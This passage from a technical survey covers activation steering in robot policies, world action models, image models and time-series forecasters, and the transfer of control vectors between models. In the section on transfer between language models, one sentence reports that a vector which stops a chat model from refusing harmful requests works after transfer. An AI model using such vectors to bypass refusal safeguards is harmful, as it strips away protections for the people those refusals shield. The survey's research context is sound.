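Reading labels from words needs no data, but it assumes that a neuron for the word "low" also lowers the arm. The alternative is to fit the direction to what the robot does. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, average a layer's hidden states over all tokens to get a single state x, then train a linear probe, which they call an observer, to predict some quantity ξ from it:

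ξ̂ = w·x + b

The quantity may be the height of a lift or the chance that the robot will grasp a mug by its handle. An operator sets a permitted range from ξ_min to ξ_max, and the method adds the smallest vector u that brings the prediction into the range:

u = (ξ_max − ξ̂)·w / ‖w‖² if the prediction is too high

u = (ξ_min − ξ̂)·w / ‖w‖² if it is too low

u = 0 otherwise

Adding u changes the prediction by w·u. In the first case, this change is exactly ξ_max − ξ̂, so the new prediction equals the limit ξ_max. The direction w is fixed, as with any control vector, but the strength depends on the input. A fixed strength would shift every prediction by the same amount, and those at the edges of the distribution would stay outside the range.

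In four VLA models, the probes recovered the gripper's position with an R² of 0.81 to 1.00 and its orientation with an R² of 0.53 to 0.99. Some of these models receive the robot's position as an input, so recovering it is unsurprising. OpenVLA doesn't, so its position information must come from the image. In every model, the probes recovered upcoming actions less accurately than current positions.

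The steering tests were closed loop and used π0.5, with 100 rollouts per method in simulation and 50 on a real arm. The table gives the share of rollouts with the wanted behaviour.

| Wanted behaviour | Unsteered | Prompt | Value vectors | Observer-based steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base (simulated) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
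| Pick a banana, not a fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

Observer-based steering performs best in every row and beats prompting by a wide margin, whereas in text, prompting usually beats steering. Even the perfect scores, 50 successes out of 50, are compatible with a failure rate of about 6%. Success in the last two rows means picking up the right object, and nobody checked whether the robot could finish the blender or oven task. The mug result took remarkably little data, since the observers were fitted on the 50 unsteered rollouts, and only 7 of those ended with a grasp by the handle.

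Another test set limits on how high the arm lifted an object. Value vectors kept the lift below 10 cm in about 74% of rollouts but never achieved a lift above 20 cm. This matches the UR5 results, where "low" worked and "high" did not. Observer-based steering handled both limits much better, but so did clipping the robot's vertical commands, which doesn't involve hidden states. Steering is more useful for the mug, because no simple rule about motor commands specifies a grasp by the handle. Another alternative, generating up to 100 candidate movements and choosing one that respects the limit, succeeded in fewer than 10% of rollouts and increased computing time by 583%, whereas steering increased it by about 1%.

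In AxBench, linear probes gave some of the worst directions for steering language models, so their success here is surprising. The variable strength may explain it. Steering with a difference of means at the same variable strength would show whether the probe's direction matters.

### An object or a place

A direction that makes a robot choose a banana might represent bananas or the place where the banana lay in the training data. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) show in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that the second possibility is serious. They recorded π0.5's hidden states during one task, then placed the robot in a different scene and gave it a new instruction. At every step, they replaced the action expert's hidden states at two layers with the recorded ones.

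The arm repeated its old path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. If the recorded states meant "pick up the soup", it should have gone to the soup in the new scene. On a real UR10e arm, the model with overwritten states carried out the recorded task instead of the instructed one in 26 of 26 rollouts with one arrangement of objects and 18 of 26 with another. Pushing the states in random directions never had this effect. When the researchers moved the recorded object 10 to 15 cm, the arm still went to the old position in all 50 rollouts, and its gripper closed on air or on whatever block was there.

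The result has limited generality. The two layers, numbered 16 and 17, are probably the last in the action expert, where a hidden state is already close to a finished movement, so replaying a path is roughly what one would expect. In two other VLA models, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, the actions resembled the recorded task only 52.1% and 57.0% of the time, where 50% means that they resembled the two tasks equally often. The robots still mostly failed the new task. Grant and colleagues also found that where a model has separate parts, the vision-language part selects the goal and the action expert produces the movement. A vector for choosing an object therefore probably belongs in the vision-language part, where Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted theirs. Swapping the banana and the fork between fitting and testing would show whether the vector follows the object.

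The same study helps explain why prompts steer these policies so weakly compared with control vectors. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA, succeeded in 99.2% of rollouts on one set of LIBERO tasks with the instruction and 96% without it. On another set, where the image doesn't show which task to do, removing the instruction cut success from 98.8% to 12%. Across the study's 420,000 rollouts, four of the five VLA models relied less on the instruction than on the image whenever the image was enough to identify the task. A prompt about *how* to do a task that is obvious from the scene may have very little influence.

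### Sparse features in robot policies

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are another source of directions. *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions*, a 2025 workshop paper by Khan, Boskov and colleagues, reports that a few SAE features can steer the discrete actions of a policy modelled on Magma, Microsoft's model for software and robot agents. According to Grant and colleagues, the SAE was trained on text and the steering controlled a simulated robot's gripper. The method is therefore an unusual case, between finding a direction in a robot policy and moving one there from a separate language model.

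Replacing a hidden state with its SAE reconstruction can break a robot policy before any steering begins. In the original OpenVLA, inserting an SAE reduced success to zero at every layer except the last. The model picks each movement from a fixed list of action tokens, so a small error is enough to make it pick the wrong one. In π0.5, Grant and colleagues tried an SAE on the average of the 50 action tokens. It explained over 95% of the variance in the hidden states, yet success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. Averaging had erased the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing. Adding a feature's decoder direction to the original hidden state avoids this problem because it doesn't replace that state with a reconstruction.

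### Steering towards success

Most control vectors change how a robot does something. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, try to make it succeed more often. They collect 15 rollouts of a task, split them into successes and failures, and record hidden states from one layer of the action expert. They then build a filter from each group, called a conceptor:

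C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

R is the covariance matrix of the group's hidden states, I is the identity matrix, and a is a setting called the aperture. Along a direction with variance λ, the conceptor multiplies a hidden state by λ/(λ + a⁻²). This is close to 1 where the states vary a lot and close to 0 where they hardly vary. The two conceptors combine into one that keeps what is typical of successes and absent from failures:

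C_steer = (C_success⁻¹ + (I − C_failure)⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

At run time, the hidden state h becomes

h ← (1 − β)h + βC_steer·h

where β, between 0 and 1, is the steering strength. Suppose a direction has a weight of 0.9 in the success conceptor and 0.1 in the failure conceptor. Its combined weight is 0.82, so at β = 0.5 the hidden state keeps 91% of its length along it. A direction with 0.9 in both has a combined weight of only 0.10, and the state keeps 55%. The method adds nothing to the hidden state. It only shrinks it, by different amounts in different directions.

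COAST is very different from a difference of means because it computes each conceptor from hidden states with their average subtracted, which removes the average gap between success and failure. If the two groups had the same spread and differed only in their averages, their conceptors would be identical.

Miao and colleagues report that COAST raises average success by more than 20 percentage points in simulation and by more than 40 on a real robot, where they ran 15 trials of each of three tasks. COAST also beat contrastive activation addition, SAE steering and light retraining on the same 15 rollouts. They think it outperforms a single vector because information about success occupies several directions in the hidden states. They also found that failures look similar across tasks while successes differ, and that a filter fitted on one task can help with another when the policy fails at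 both in similar ways.

Part of the gain in simulation comes from testing on undertrained models. Fully trained VLA models rarely fail on two of the three benchmarks, so Miao and colleagues used checkpoints from early in training for those two. More training would presumably have fixed many of the same failures. The third benchmark, RoboCasa, is a better test because the models tested on it, GR00T N1.5 and Diffusion Policy, were fully trained.

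COAST gives an engineer less control than a vector for height does. It has one setting, which makes the robot more likely to complete the task it was already attempting, and the engineer can't tell from the filter what changed. It may be very useful as a repair, but it is hardly an interpretable control.

### Why a constant push can make a robot fail

Like a driving planner, a robot policy acts many times a second, so a constant push affects every action. Suppose that a policy closes a tenth of the gap between the gripper's height h and its target height g at each step, and that steering adds a constant b:

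h ← h + 0.1(g − h) + b

The height h stops changing when the correction cancels the push, at h = g + 10b. With b = 2 mm, the gripper settles 2 cm above its target. While the robot carries a mug across a table, this offset is harmless and may be what the operator wants. When the robot reaches down to grasp the mug, the same offset can make it miss. A weaker push would allow the grasp but hardly change the path.

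*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Babu, Kotevska and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which a robot had to put a mug in a microwave. Constant steering towards greater height made the robot lift the mug so high that it hit the top of the microwave.

Feedback is the standard solution in control engineering. Instead of fixing the steering strength in advance, a controller measures the result and adjusts the strength as the robot moves. At time step t, the steering error is the difference between the target value of a property and its current value:

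eₜ = c* − cₜ

The target height is twice the gripper's starting height, and the target speed is 30 cm/s. Babu and colleagues define the ideal controller as the one whose steering strengths minimise the sum of future errors. Taken literally, the formula rewards overshooting, because a gripper above its target has a negative error, which lowers the sum. Minimising the sum of squared errors would avoid this.

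### A learned controller

Their first controller is a conventional proportional-integral-derivative one, which computes a single strength from the current error, its running total and its rate of change. Their second is a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning. At each step it receives

sₜ = (aₜ, aₜ − aₜ₋₁, αₜ₋₁, t/T)

where aₜ contains the activations of ten chosen neurons, αₜ₋₁ contains the strengths it set at the previous step, and t/T is the fraction of the rollout that has passed. It outputs a separate new strength for each neuron. During training, it earns the reward

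rₜ = r_steer + λ·r_task

The first term is the current height or speed, the second is a reward for completing the task, and λ sets the balance between them. Babu and colleagues train one network per task, starting from the strengths the conventional controller chose. Without this starting point, the success rate fell from 75% to 65%.

The network doesn't receive the arm's height or speed as input. The network can respond to them only to the extent that the ten neurons reflect them, so the feedback is less direct than it appears from the error formula.

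Babu and colleagues tested both controllers with OpenVLA on four sets of LIBERO tasks. The constant baselines use the method of Häon and colleagues. The figures below are averages over the four sets.

| Steering | Height (m) | Success, steering height | Speed (cm/s) | Success, steering speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 71.4% | 14.2 | 71.4% |
| Constant, α = 5 | 0.79 | 70.8% | 14.4 | 71.6% |
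| Constant, α = 10 | 0.79 | 71.3% | 14.1 | 57.9% |
| Constant, α = 20 | 0.76 | 27.4% | 12.3 | 1.9% |
| Conventional controller | 0.79 | 71.0% | 14.3 | 72.5% |
| Learned controller | 0.79 | 73.9% | 14.2 | 76.1% |

On LIBERO, feedback preserved success mainly by steering very little. The learned controller has a slightly higher success rate than no steering, whereas strong constant steering ruins the policy, but the controller hardly changes height or speed.

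Average height is a crude measure, because the gripper has to come down to pick things up. Babu and colleagues therefore also report the area above a threshold, which adds up how far and how long the gripper stays above a certain height. On this measure too, the learned controller and the unsteered model have almost the same average, about 96. This measure is also flawed, because it grows with the length of the rollout, and a robot that fails usually keeps going until time runs out. With another model, X-VLA, strong constant steering nearly quadrupled the area while the average height fell slightly, and long, unsuccessful rollouts would explain both changes.

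The choice of neurons may explain why so little changed. Babu and colleagues selected ten neurons using the words "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" and "backward", and the conventional controller applies the same strength to all of them. If the set includes neurons for opposite directions, their effects partly cancel.

Feedback did better on simulated pick-and-place tasks from BridgeData V2. The learned controller raised the average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s and the success rate from 40% to 48.9%. Constant steering was faster, at 25.2 cm/s, but succeeded only 14.9% of the time. Feedback should produce a moderate effect without the added failures, but that doesn't explain why success improved. The network was trained on each task with a reward for completing it, so some of the gain probably comes from reinforcement learning rather than better speed control. Training the same network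 with the task reward alone would separate the two.

### Optimal control in world action models

A world action model predicts both what the robot's cameras will show next and what the robot should do. Engineers usually build one from a video generator, so its core is a diffusion transformer instead of a language model. Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) steered three such models to cope with a rotated camera, an unusual starting position of the gripper, or random noise in the image (*Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*).

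The contrast sets for noise are unusually well controlled because the model runs on the same image with and without noise. The simplest method subtracts the mean activation for noisy images from the mean for clean ones and adds the resulting vector at a constant strength. For the gripper, the contrast is between successful and failed rollouts.

Their more elaborate method treats the layers of the network like moments in time. A push at one layer changes what the next layer receives, and later layers can amplify or undo it. The method therefore plans all the pushes together. It first compresses each hidden state x to 64 numbers, z = Px, which retain most of the differences between the two groups. Along the unit vector v from "noisy" to "clean", the shortfall from a target strength s* is

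ε = s* − v·z

and the deviation to be corrected is δ = −εv. Over a small range, each layer l acts almost like a matrix, so

δₗ₊₁ = Aₗδₗ + Bₗuₗ

where uₗ is the push at that layer. The method chooses the pushes that minimise

Σ (δₗᵀQδₗ + uₗᵀRuₗ)

plus a similar penalty on the deviation after the last layer. Q sets the cost of missing the target and R the cost of pushing. This is a linear quadratic regulator, a classic tool of control theory, and its solution has the simple form uₗ = −Kₗδₗ. With one layer left and a single number instead of 64, the cost is q(Aδ + Bu)² + ru², and the best push is

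u = −qAB·δ / (qB² + r)

If all the constants are 1, the push corrects half of the deviation. Raising r weakens the push. When a hidden state is already at its target, δ is zero and so is the push. Because r grows along each planned sequence of actions, steering mostly affects the earliest actions.

The feedback here runs from layer to layer inside the network. It can correct a hidden state that is off target, but it can't correct errors in the arm's movement because it doesn't measure the arm.

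All success rates below are averages over several LIBERO tasks. The prompt baseline splits the instruction into smaller steps.

| Model and disturbance | No steering | Prompt | Constant vector | Optimal control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy, camera | 46.0% | 46.7% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| Cosmos-Policy, gripper | 61.3% | 60.7% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Cosmos-Policy, noise | 26.7% | 0.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
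| DiT4DiT, gripper | 65.7% | n/a | 65.8% | 71.7% |
| DiT4DiT, noise | 15.6% | n/a | 43.3% | 48.9% |
| LingBot-VA, camera | 48.0% | n/a | 41.0% | 51.0% |
| LingBot-VA, gripper | 72.0% | n/a | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| LingBot-VA, noise | 59.0% | n/a | 38.0% | 56.0% |

The constant vector produces the biggest improvement in the table, 41 points. Optimal control has the higher average in the other seven rows, but each average has a standard error of about 4 or 5 points, so most of its leads over the constant vector could be due to chance. Optimal control's gains over no steering are more convincing for Cosmos-Policy and for DiT4DiT with noise.

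A constant vector is also sensitive to the choice of strength. With noisy images, Cosmos-Policy succeeded 51% of the time at a strength of 0.05, 67% at 0.1, 33% at 0.15 and never at 0.2. The 67.3% in the table is the best of these results, and the strength was chosen on the same tasks, so it probably overstates how well a constant vector would do with a strength chosen in advance. Optimal control also has settings to tune, but its push shrinks as the hidden state approaches the target, which limits the damage from overshooting. With noisy images, the constant vector lowered LingBot-VA's success rate by 21 points, while optimal control lowered it by only 3.

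Hong and colleagues predicted that LingBot-VA would be hard to steer. They reduced the hidden states to the three directions along which the contrasting pairs differed most, then measured how well a flat boundary separated the two groups in those three dimensions. The groups separated clearly in Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT but poorly in LingBot-VA, and across tasks and models, better separation went with larger gains. Reducing the dimensions first is important because a flat boundary can nearly always separate two groups perfectly when there are fewer examples than dimensions, which would make ordinary probe accuracy meaningless.

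Hong and colleagues used the same check to decide which tasks could share a vector. For Cosmos-Policy, a camera vector from one task also helped with some other tasks, which were chosen because their hidden states separated in a similar way. The researchers know of no way to predict such groups without analysing each setting, so the averages describe favourable cases.

A simpler way to handle noisy images is to filter out the noise before the image reaches the model. A rotated camera is harder to correct in the image, and under rotation the constant vector improved results in Cosmos-Policy by only 3 points, compared with 13 for optimal control.

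## Can a vector taken from a language model be used in another model?

It can, but usually not by copying it. RedMotion's hidden states have 128 numbers and those of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, have 2,304, so one model's vector can't be added to the other's hidden state. Equal sizes wouldn't help much, because the directions that represent features differ between training runs. The two alternatives are to use a second model that was built from the language model or to learn a map between the two models' hidden states.

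### The same concept along different axes

Suppose model A's hidden states are pairs of numbers, with formality along (1, 0) and happiness along (0, 1). A text with the state (3, 1) is very formal and slightly happy, and the next layer computes its formality as (1, 0)·(3, 1) = 3.

Now make model B by giving every hidden state a quarter turn anticlockwise,

(x, y) → (−y, x)

and turning the next layer's weights to match. The same text has the state (−1, 3) in B. Formality lies along (0, 1), and the next layer reads it as (0, 1)·(−1, 3) = 3. The two models give identical outputs for every input, so training has no reason to prefer one to the other.

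Happiness in B lies along (−1, 0), so copying A's formality vector, (1, 0), into B makes the text sadder and leaves its formality unchanged. Applying the quarter turn to the vector first fixes this, since it takes (1, 0) to (0, 1), which is B's formality direction. With real models, nobody knows the rotation in advance, and two separately trained models are never exact rotations of each other.

### When the second model contains the first

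Developers often build a multimodal model by attaching an image encoder to a pretrained language model and training the combination further. The combined model starts from the language model's weights and keeps its hidden size, so most directions in its activation space should also keep their meaning. Word labels still apply in robot policies for the same reason.

*Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes adding vectors from text-only Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models to PaliGemma2 and Idefics3, which were built from those models. In a small demonstration, the researchers showed PaliGemma2 a yellow-orange image and added a "red" direction from a text model's sparse autoencoder (SAE) to the image tokens. As they increased the strength, the model's top prediction for the colour changed from yellow-orange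 to orange and then to red.

The main test used a vector equal to the mean hidden state of words about spatial relations minus the mean for the other words in the same sentences. Adding this vector raised accuracy on questions about where objects are in a picture from 76.0% to 83.3% in the 3-billion-parameter PaliGemma2, from 79.3% to 83.3% in the larger PaliGemma2, and from 73.3% to 80.7% in Idefics3. The best of 30 prompts changed accuracy by at most two points and lowered it in two of the three models. A similar vector for counting added less than three points.

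The test set had 150 questions, so the largest gain amounts to 11 more correct answers. Making the vectors required no images, but choosing the layer and strength required 500 to 600 labelled questions about images. In both PaliGemma2 models, most of the gain came from steering the question tokens. Steering the image tokens alone raised the score by 2.7 points in the smaller model and lowered it by 0.7 in the larger, so the vector may improve how the model processes the question more than how it processes the image.

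On five other datasets, with the layer and strength fixed in advance, the gain averaged 7.6 points, compared with 1.0 for prompting. The average falls to about 5.7 without the largest contributor, Idefics3's rise from 59.8% to 94.0% on counting simple shapes.

Some newer models use the same weights to generate text and images. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) made difference-of-means vectors in three such models from 100 pairs of sentences, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and added them while the model was generating an image. They also made vectors from pairs of edited images and added them while the model was generating text. A language model judged whether each steered output showed more of the concept than the unsteered one, and the researchers divided each transferred vector's score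 by the score of a vector made in the output's own medium.

On this measure, text vectors steered images about as well as image vectors did (an average ratio of 1.04), while image vectors recovered 0.68 of the effect on text. The first ratio is high partly because in two of the three models the image vectors steered images only about half as well as in the third. Emotion transferred well in both directions, at 0.95. Left versus right failed almost completely, at 0.08 from text to images and 0.01 from images to text, which is discouraging for using text vectors to steer a vehicle.

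In one of the models in the same study, happy and sad images have similar hidden states on average, while happy sentences are over ten times further from the happy images than the sad images are. Text and images occupy separate regions, yet the step from sad to happy points in a somewhat similar direction in both, with a cosine similarity of 0.47. A control vector is such a step, so it can transfer even when the hidden states are very different. Transferred vectors can also have odd effects. A vector for formal language made people in images wear formal clothes, and one for low image resolution made text shorter and less certain.

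### Learning a map between two models

When neither model contains the other, an experimenter can feed the same N inputs to both and learn how their hidden states correspond. Call the source model's states a₁ to a_N and the target's b₁ to b_N. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, finds the matrix W and offset c that minimise

Σ ‖W·aᵢ + c − bᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖²

If A and B hold the two sets of states as rows, each with its average subtracted, the solution is

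W = BᵀA(AᵀA + λI)⁻¹

If the map h → Wh + c converts the source model's hidden states into the target model's, then a control vector v from the source becomes Wv in the target. The offset c cancels because a control vector is a difference between states.

In the two-dimensional example, where the offset is zero, two pairs of states are enough to recover the quarter turn. A map from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, whose states have 3,584 numbers, has 8.3 million weights. Determining them without the penalty requires more than 2,304 varied inputs. With fewer inputs, the usual remedy is to compress both sets of states to their main directions first, as *PRISM* (2026) and *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) do.

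The harder requirement is a set of inputs that both models can process, or matched versions of each input, such as a photo and its caption. The inputs also have to vary in the property of interest, because a map learned from cooking texts, for example, contains no information about where to send an honesty vector.

### Between language models

Any text can serve as paired data for fitting a map between two language models, and the evidence that vectors transfer between them is fairly good. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose that a linear map relates the hidden states of models with the same tokenizer and training data. They fitted one from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B on ten million tokens. Vectors mapped from the small model made the large one mention dogs or write in French. After transfer in either direction, a vector that stops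 a chat model from refusing harmful requests worked about as well as one made in the target model, although each plotted result averages only 15 responses.

Their formula for the transferred vector keeps the offset, the same slip that Taş and Wagner make with the decoder bias.

Bello and colleagues also offer a more theoretical argument, which doesn't hold up. They tried to predict the 16,384 SAE feature directions of the small model from those of the large one with a linear map, and they call the remaining error of about 114 strong evidence for a shared space. If each feature direction has length one, as is usual for these SAEs, the total length to explain is √16,384 = 128. A linear map from 3,584 columns can fit a share of 3,584/16,384, or 22%, of the squared length of completely unrelated directions. That leaves an error of

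128 × √(1 − 0.22) ≈ 113

so the result is what chance would give. They found much larger errors for random matrices, but that would happen if the random matrices simply contained larger numbers. The steering results don't depend on this argument.

Some vectors transfer poorly even between models in the same family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports results for vectors that switch the output language. For Bulgarian, a vector made in Gemma-2-2B succeeded 31% of the time, while one transferred from Gemma-2-9B succeeded 1% of the time. For Czech, the figures were 42% and 2%. Vectors for more common languages transferred better, perhaps because the data for the map between the models contained more text in those languages.

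Results across model families are positive but less consistent. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) moved a sycophancy vector from Llama to Qwen through a dictionary of features that the two models share. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), vectors moved by a rotation scored 5.6 points lower on faithfulness than vectors made in the target model. Bello and colleagues note that *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, by Oozeer and others (2025), relied mainly on a nonlinear map and had mixed or negative results with linear ones. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes a study by Agarwal of all 20 ordered pairs of five models. Transferred vectors had a win rate of 71.0%, compared with 68.0% for native ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

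### From text to models that see

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, get closest to the literal question, because they move vectors from text-only language models into image models, including some that have never been trained on text. Their vectors don't come from contrast sets. For each word, they compute the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word:

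v = Jᵀu

Here u is the vector the model uses at its output to score the word, and J is the average rate at which the final hidden states change when the state at that layer changes.

This gives them paired data without shared inputs. An image classifier can't read the word "elephant", but it has an output for elephants, and v can be computed for that output too. Each word or class name that both models can output supplies one pair. From these they fit a rotation, which preserves lengths and angles:

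R = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YᵀX

The matrices X and Y each hold one model's vectors for the same words, one word per row, with the average subtracted. The rotation R is tested on words left out of the fit. Between language models of different families, R transferred 92% as much of a word's pattern of side effects as the best linear map did.

The table shows what happened when they steered image models.

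| Model steered | Measure | Language model's vector | Model's own vector | Map fitted on mismatched words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, which answers questions about images | Names the new object in the steered half of a photo | 92% | 100% | 0% |
| SDXL, an image generator | Draws the new object | 55% | 89% | 0.2% or less |
| 19 ImageNet classifiers, trained without text | Rise in the class's log-odds | 3.10 | 13.5 | 0.06 |

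In the first row, the photo shows two dogs side by side. Murphy and Brostow add the vector for "elephant" minus "dog" to the image tokens of one half, and the model then describes an elephant in that half only. This local effect suggests that the vector changes what the model detects in the image. That doesn't explain the whole effect, because a similar intervention on plain grey images still made the model name the new object 26% of the time. The test also covers only 12 kinds of object.

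Qwen3-VL and SDXL both learned from images paired with text, which may have aligned their axes with language. That explanation cannot apply to the classifiers in the last row, but their result is much weaker. A rise of 3 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 20, for example from a million to one against to 50,000 to one against. The classifier's own vector multiplies them by more than 700,000. Closely related classes share two-thirds of the rise from the language model's vector, so it conveys the general category better than the specific class.

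Simple statistics about word use can produce a good share of this transfer without a language model. GloVe vectors, which researchers compute by counting which words occur near each other, made Qwen3-VL name the new object in 51% of whole-image tests, compared with 87% for the language models' vectors. In SDXL, the figures were 43% and 55%.

The transfer also isn't yet a convenient way to steer models. To fit the rotation, Murphy and Brostow first compute the image model's own vectors for hundreds or thousands of words. They could compute its vector for "elephant" just as easily, and that vector works better than the transferred one. The transfer is still interesting as evidence about how models are organised.

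### The platonic representation hypothesis

These experiments grew out of the hypothesis that neural networks converge on the same statistical model of reality as they grow, even when some learn from text and others from images. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue for it in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), named after Plato's ideal forms, of which ordinary things are imperfect copies. Their main evidence is that larger vision and language models match more closely in which items they represent as similar. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that the test compares whether two models place the same data points close together.

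Critics dispute both the measurements of similarity between models and their interpretation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) objects that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears only with one measure, the overlap between each item's nearest neighbours. A paper by Gröger and others, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), offers an "Aristotelian" alternative. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), it argues that some of the apparent agreement may be spurious, because chance correlations are more likely in larger representations. *The Concept of Representation in ML* adds the philosophical objection that correlations can't settle what a state represents. A state that is active for dogs and also for foxes at dusk could mean "dog", with occasional mistakes, or "dog or fox at dusk". *The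 Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations align but finds the claim about an underlying reality too unclear to evaluate.

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the hypothesis as convergence "up to some transform", and a control vector can transfer only if that transform is roughly linear. Agreement about nearest neighbours doesn't guarantee this, since bending a flat sheet keeps neighbouring points together but turns a straight arrow in different directions at different places. Even if a good linear map puts the vector in the right place, the later layers may not respond to it, and Murphy and Brostow found image encoders whose later layers seem not to. DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, resembles language models in its hidden states but not in how those states affect its outputs.

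The hypothesis also doesn't imply that a model has concepts it had no reason to learn. If two models converge because they observe the same world, they should agree about the parts that both observe. A motion forecaster receives a few seconds of positions and a road map. It may well share the concepts "fast" and "turning" with a language model, but there is no reason to expect it to have a direction for honesty.

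### Motion, audio and time series

None of the studies in this report maps a language model's vector into a motion forecaster, an audio generator or a time-series model. Someone may have tried, since only one search covered audio and none specifically covered motion forecasters or time-series models.

The closest work on motion is again by Murphy and Brostow, who studied video classifiers trained without text. They fitted a rotation between two classifiers on some actions, then used it to steer one with the other's vectors on different actions. This changed the classifier's answer to the intended action in 48% to 68% of clips. For 40 actions common to both, the video models' word directions also resembled those of language models more than chance would predict. But Murphy and Brostow steered video models only with vectors from other video models, and these models recognise movement but don't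 generate it.

In audio, researchers have taken vectors from speech instead. *Steering Speech-Language Models* (2026) computes a transcription vector for Qwen2-Audio from recordings. Adding this vector when the model was already prompted reduced the word error rate from 4.18% to 3.75%, while a random vector of the same length made transcription worse. *Nudging Hidden States* (2026) builds a vector for step-by-step reasoning from spoken questions. Models like these contain a language model, so trying a vector from the original text model would be easy.

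A forecaster such as RedMotion has no language model inside it and no outputs that correspond to words, so a language model's vector can be transferred to it only through a map learned from paired data. Someone would have to write descriptions of thousands of recorded traffic scenes, run the descriptions through a language model and the recordings through the forecaster, and fit the map W from the language model's 2,304 numbers to the forecaster's 128. Once the descriptions exist, however, it is easier to get a vector for "nervous driving" by comparing the forecaster's hidden states for scenes described as nervous with those for the rest, which is an ordinary contrast set. The map would be worth fitting only for properties that the descriptions never mention, and it is least likely to be accurate for those properties.

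## Time-series forecasters

A time-series foundation model forecasts quantities recorded at regular intervals, such as electricity demand, river flow or share prices. *Foundation Models for Time Series* (2025) explains that developers pretrain these models on data from many fields so that they learn common patterns like trends and seasonal cycles. The models take numbers as input, so a user can't ask in words for a forecast with a stronger upward trend. They are also convenient for testing control vectors, because a formula can generate two series that differ in only one property, which is nearly impossible with recorded traffic.

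### Patches and tokens

*Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models* (Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues, 2025) steered two models, MOMENT and Chronos, that represent numbers very differently.

MOMENT cuts a series into short stretches of equal length, called patches, and turns each into an embedding. It is pretrained to reconstruct patches that are hidden from it. As *Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) describes, Chronos scales each value and rounds it to one of 4,096 bins. Each bin is a token. An encoder processes the past values, and a decoder predicts the future one token at a time. Chronos therefore works much like a language model whose tokens represent numbers instead of words. A hidden state in MOMENT represents a patch, while one in Chronos's encoder represents a single value.

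### Contrast sets from formulas

Wiliński and colleagues generated straight lines and waves:

y = mt + b

y = a·sin(2πt/f) + mt + b

Here m is the slope, a is the amplitude and f is the period. Flat lines have m = 0 and a random height b between −30 and 30. Rising lines have slopes between 0.5 and 1, and falling lines have slopes between −1 and −0.5. Every wave has an amplitude of 50 and a period of 128 steps, and starts at the same point in its cycle.

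These sets are less varied than they look, because MOMENT normalises its inputs. If it does so in the usual way, by subtracting a series' mean and dividing by its standard deviation, a rising line becomes

(mt + b − (m·t̄ + b)) / (m·s) = (t − t̄)/s

where t̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the time steps. The slope and height have both disappeared, so all rising lines give the model the same input. All flat lines become zero, and all waves without a trend become the same wave. However many series the experimenter generates, each contrast set then amounts to a single pair, which is the weakness that averaging over many pairs was meant to fix in language models.

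### Locating a concept

To find where MOMENT separates two kinds of series, Wiliński and colleagues trained a linear probe for every layer and patch. They then computed Fisher's linear discriminant ratio, which compares the distance between the two class means with the spread inside the classes:

LDR = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

Apart from a factor of two, this ratio is the inverse of the class-distance measure that Taş and Wagner used for traffic. Wiliński and colleagues rescaled the ratios so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1, so their maps show where separation is best but not how good it is.

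Telling a wave from a flat line required patches from the whole series, while the first and last patches were enough to tell a rising line from a falling one. Normalised rising and falling lines are furthest apart at their ends, so the second result may reflect the data more than the model. The researchers found no particular place where MOMENT distinguishes amplitudes, and they suggest that normalisation is the reason. This makes sense, because normalisation removes amplitude differences before they reach the hidden states, so a control vector cannot represent them.

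### The steering matrix

For each layer and token position, Wiliński and colleagues took the median hidden state of one class and subtracted the median of the other. The differences for layer i form a table Sᵢ with one row per token, and the tables for all layers together make up the steering matrix. At run time, every layer receives its own table:

hᵢ ← hᵢ + λSᵢ

This differs from the traffic experiments, where each time step received the same vector.

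Given a flat series, both models produced a trend, a wave or a combination of the two, depending on the matrix. To combine them, the researchers mixed two matrices with a weight β, in effect

S = (1 − β)·S_wave + β·S_trend

so β = 0.5 gives a rising wave. The Chronos outputs are forecasts, but the MOMENT outputs are reconstructions of the input, so in MOMENT's case steering changed how the model redrew a series and not what it predicted would come next.

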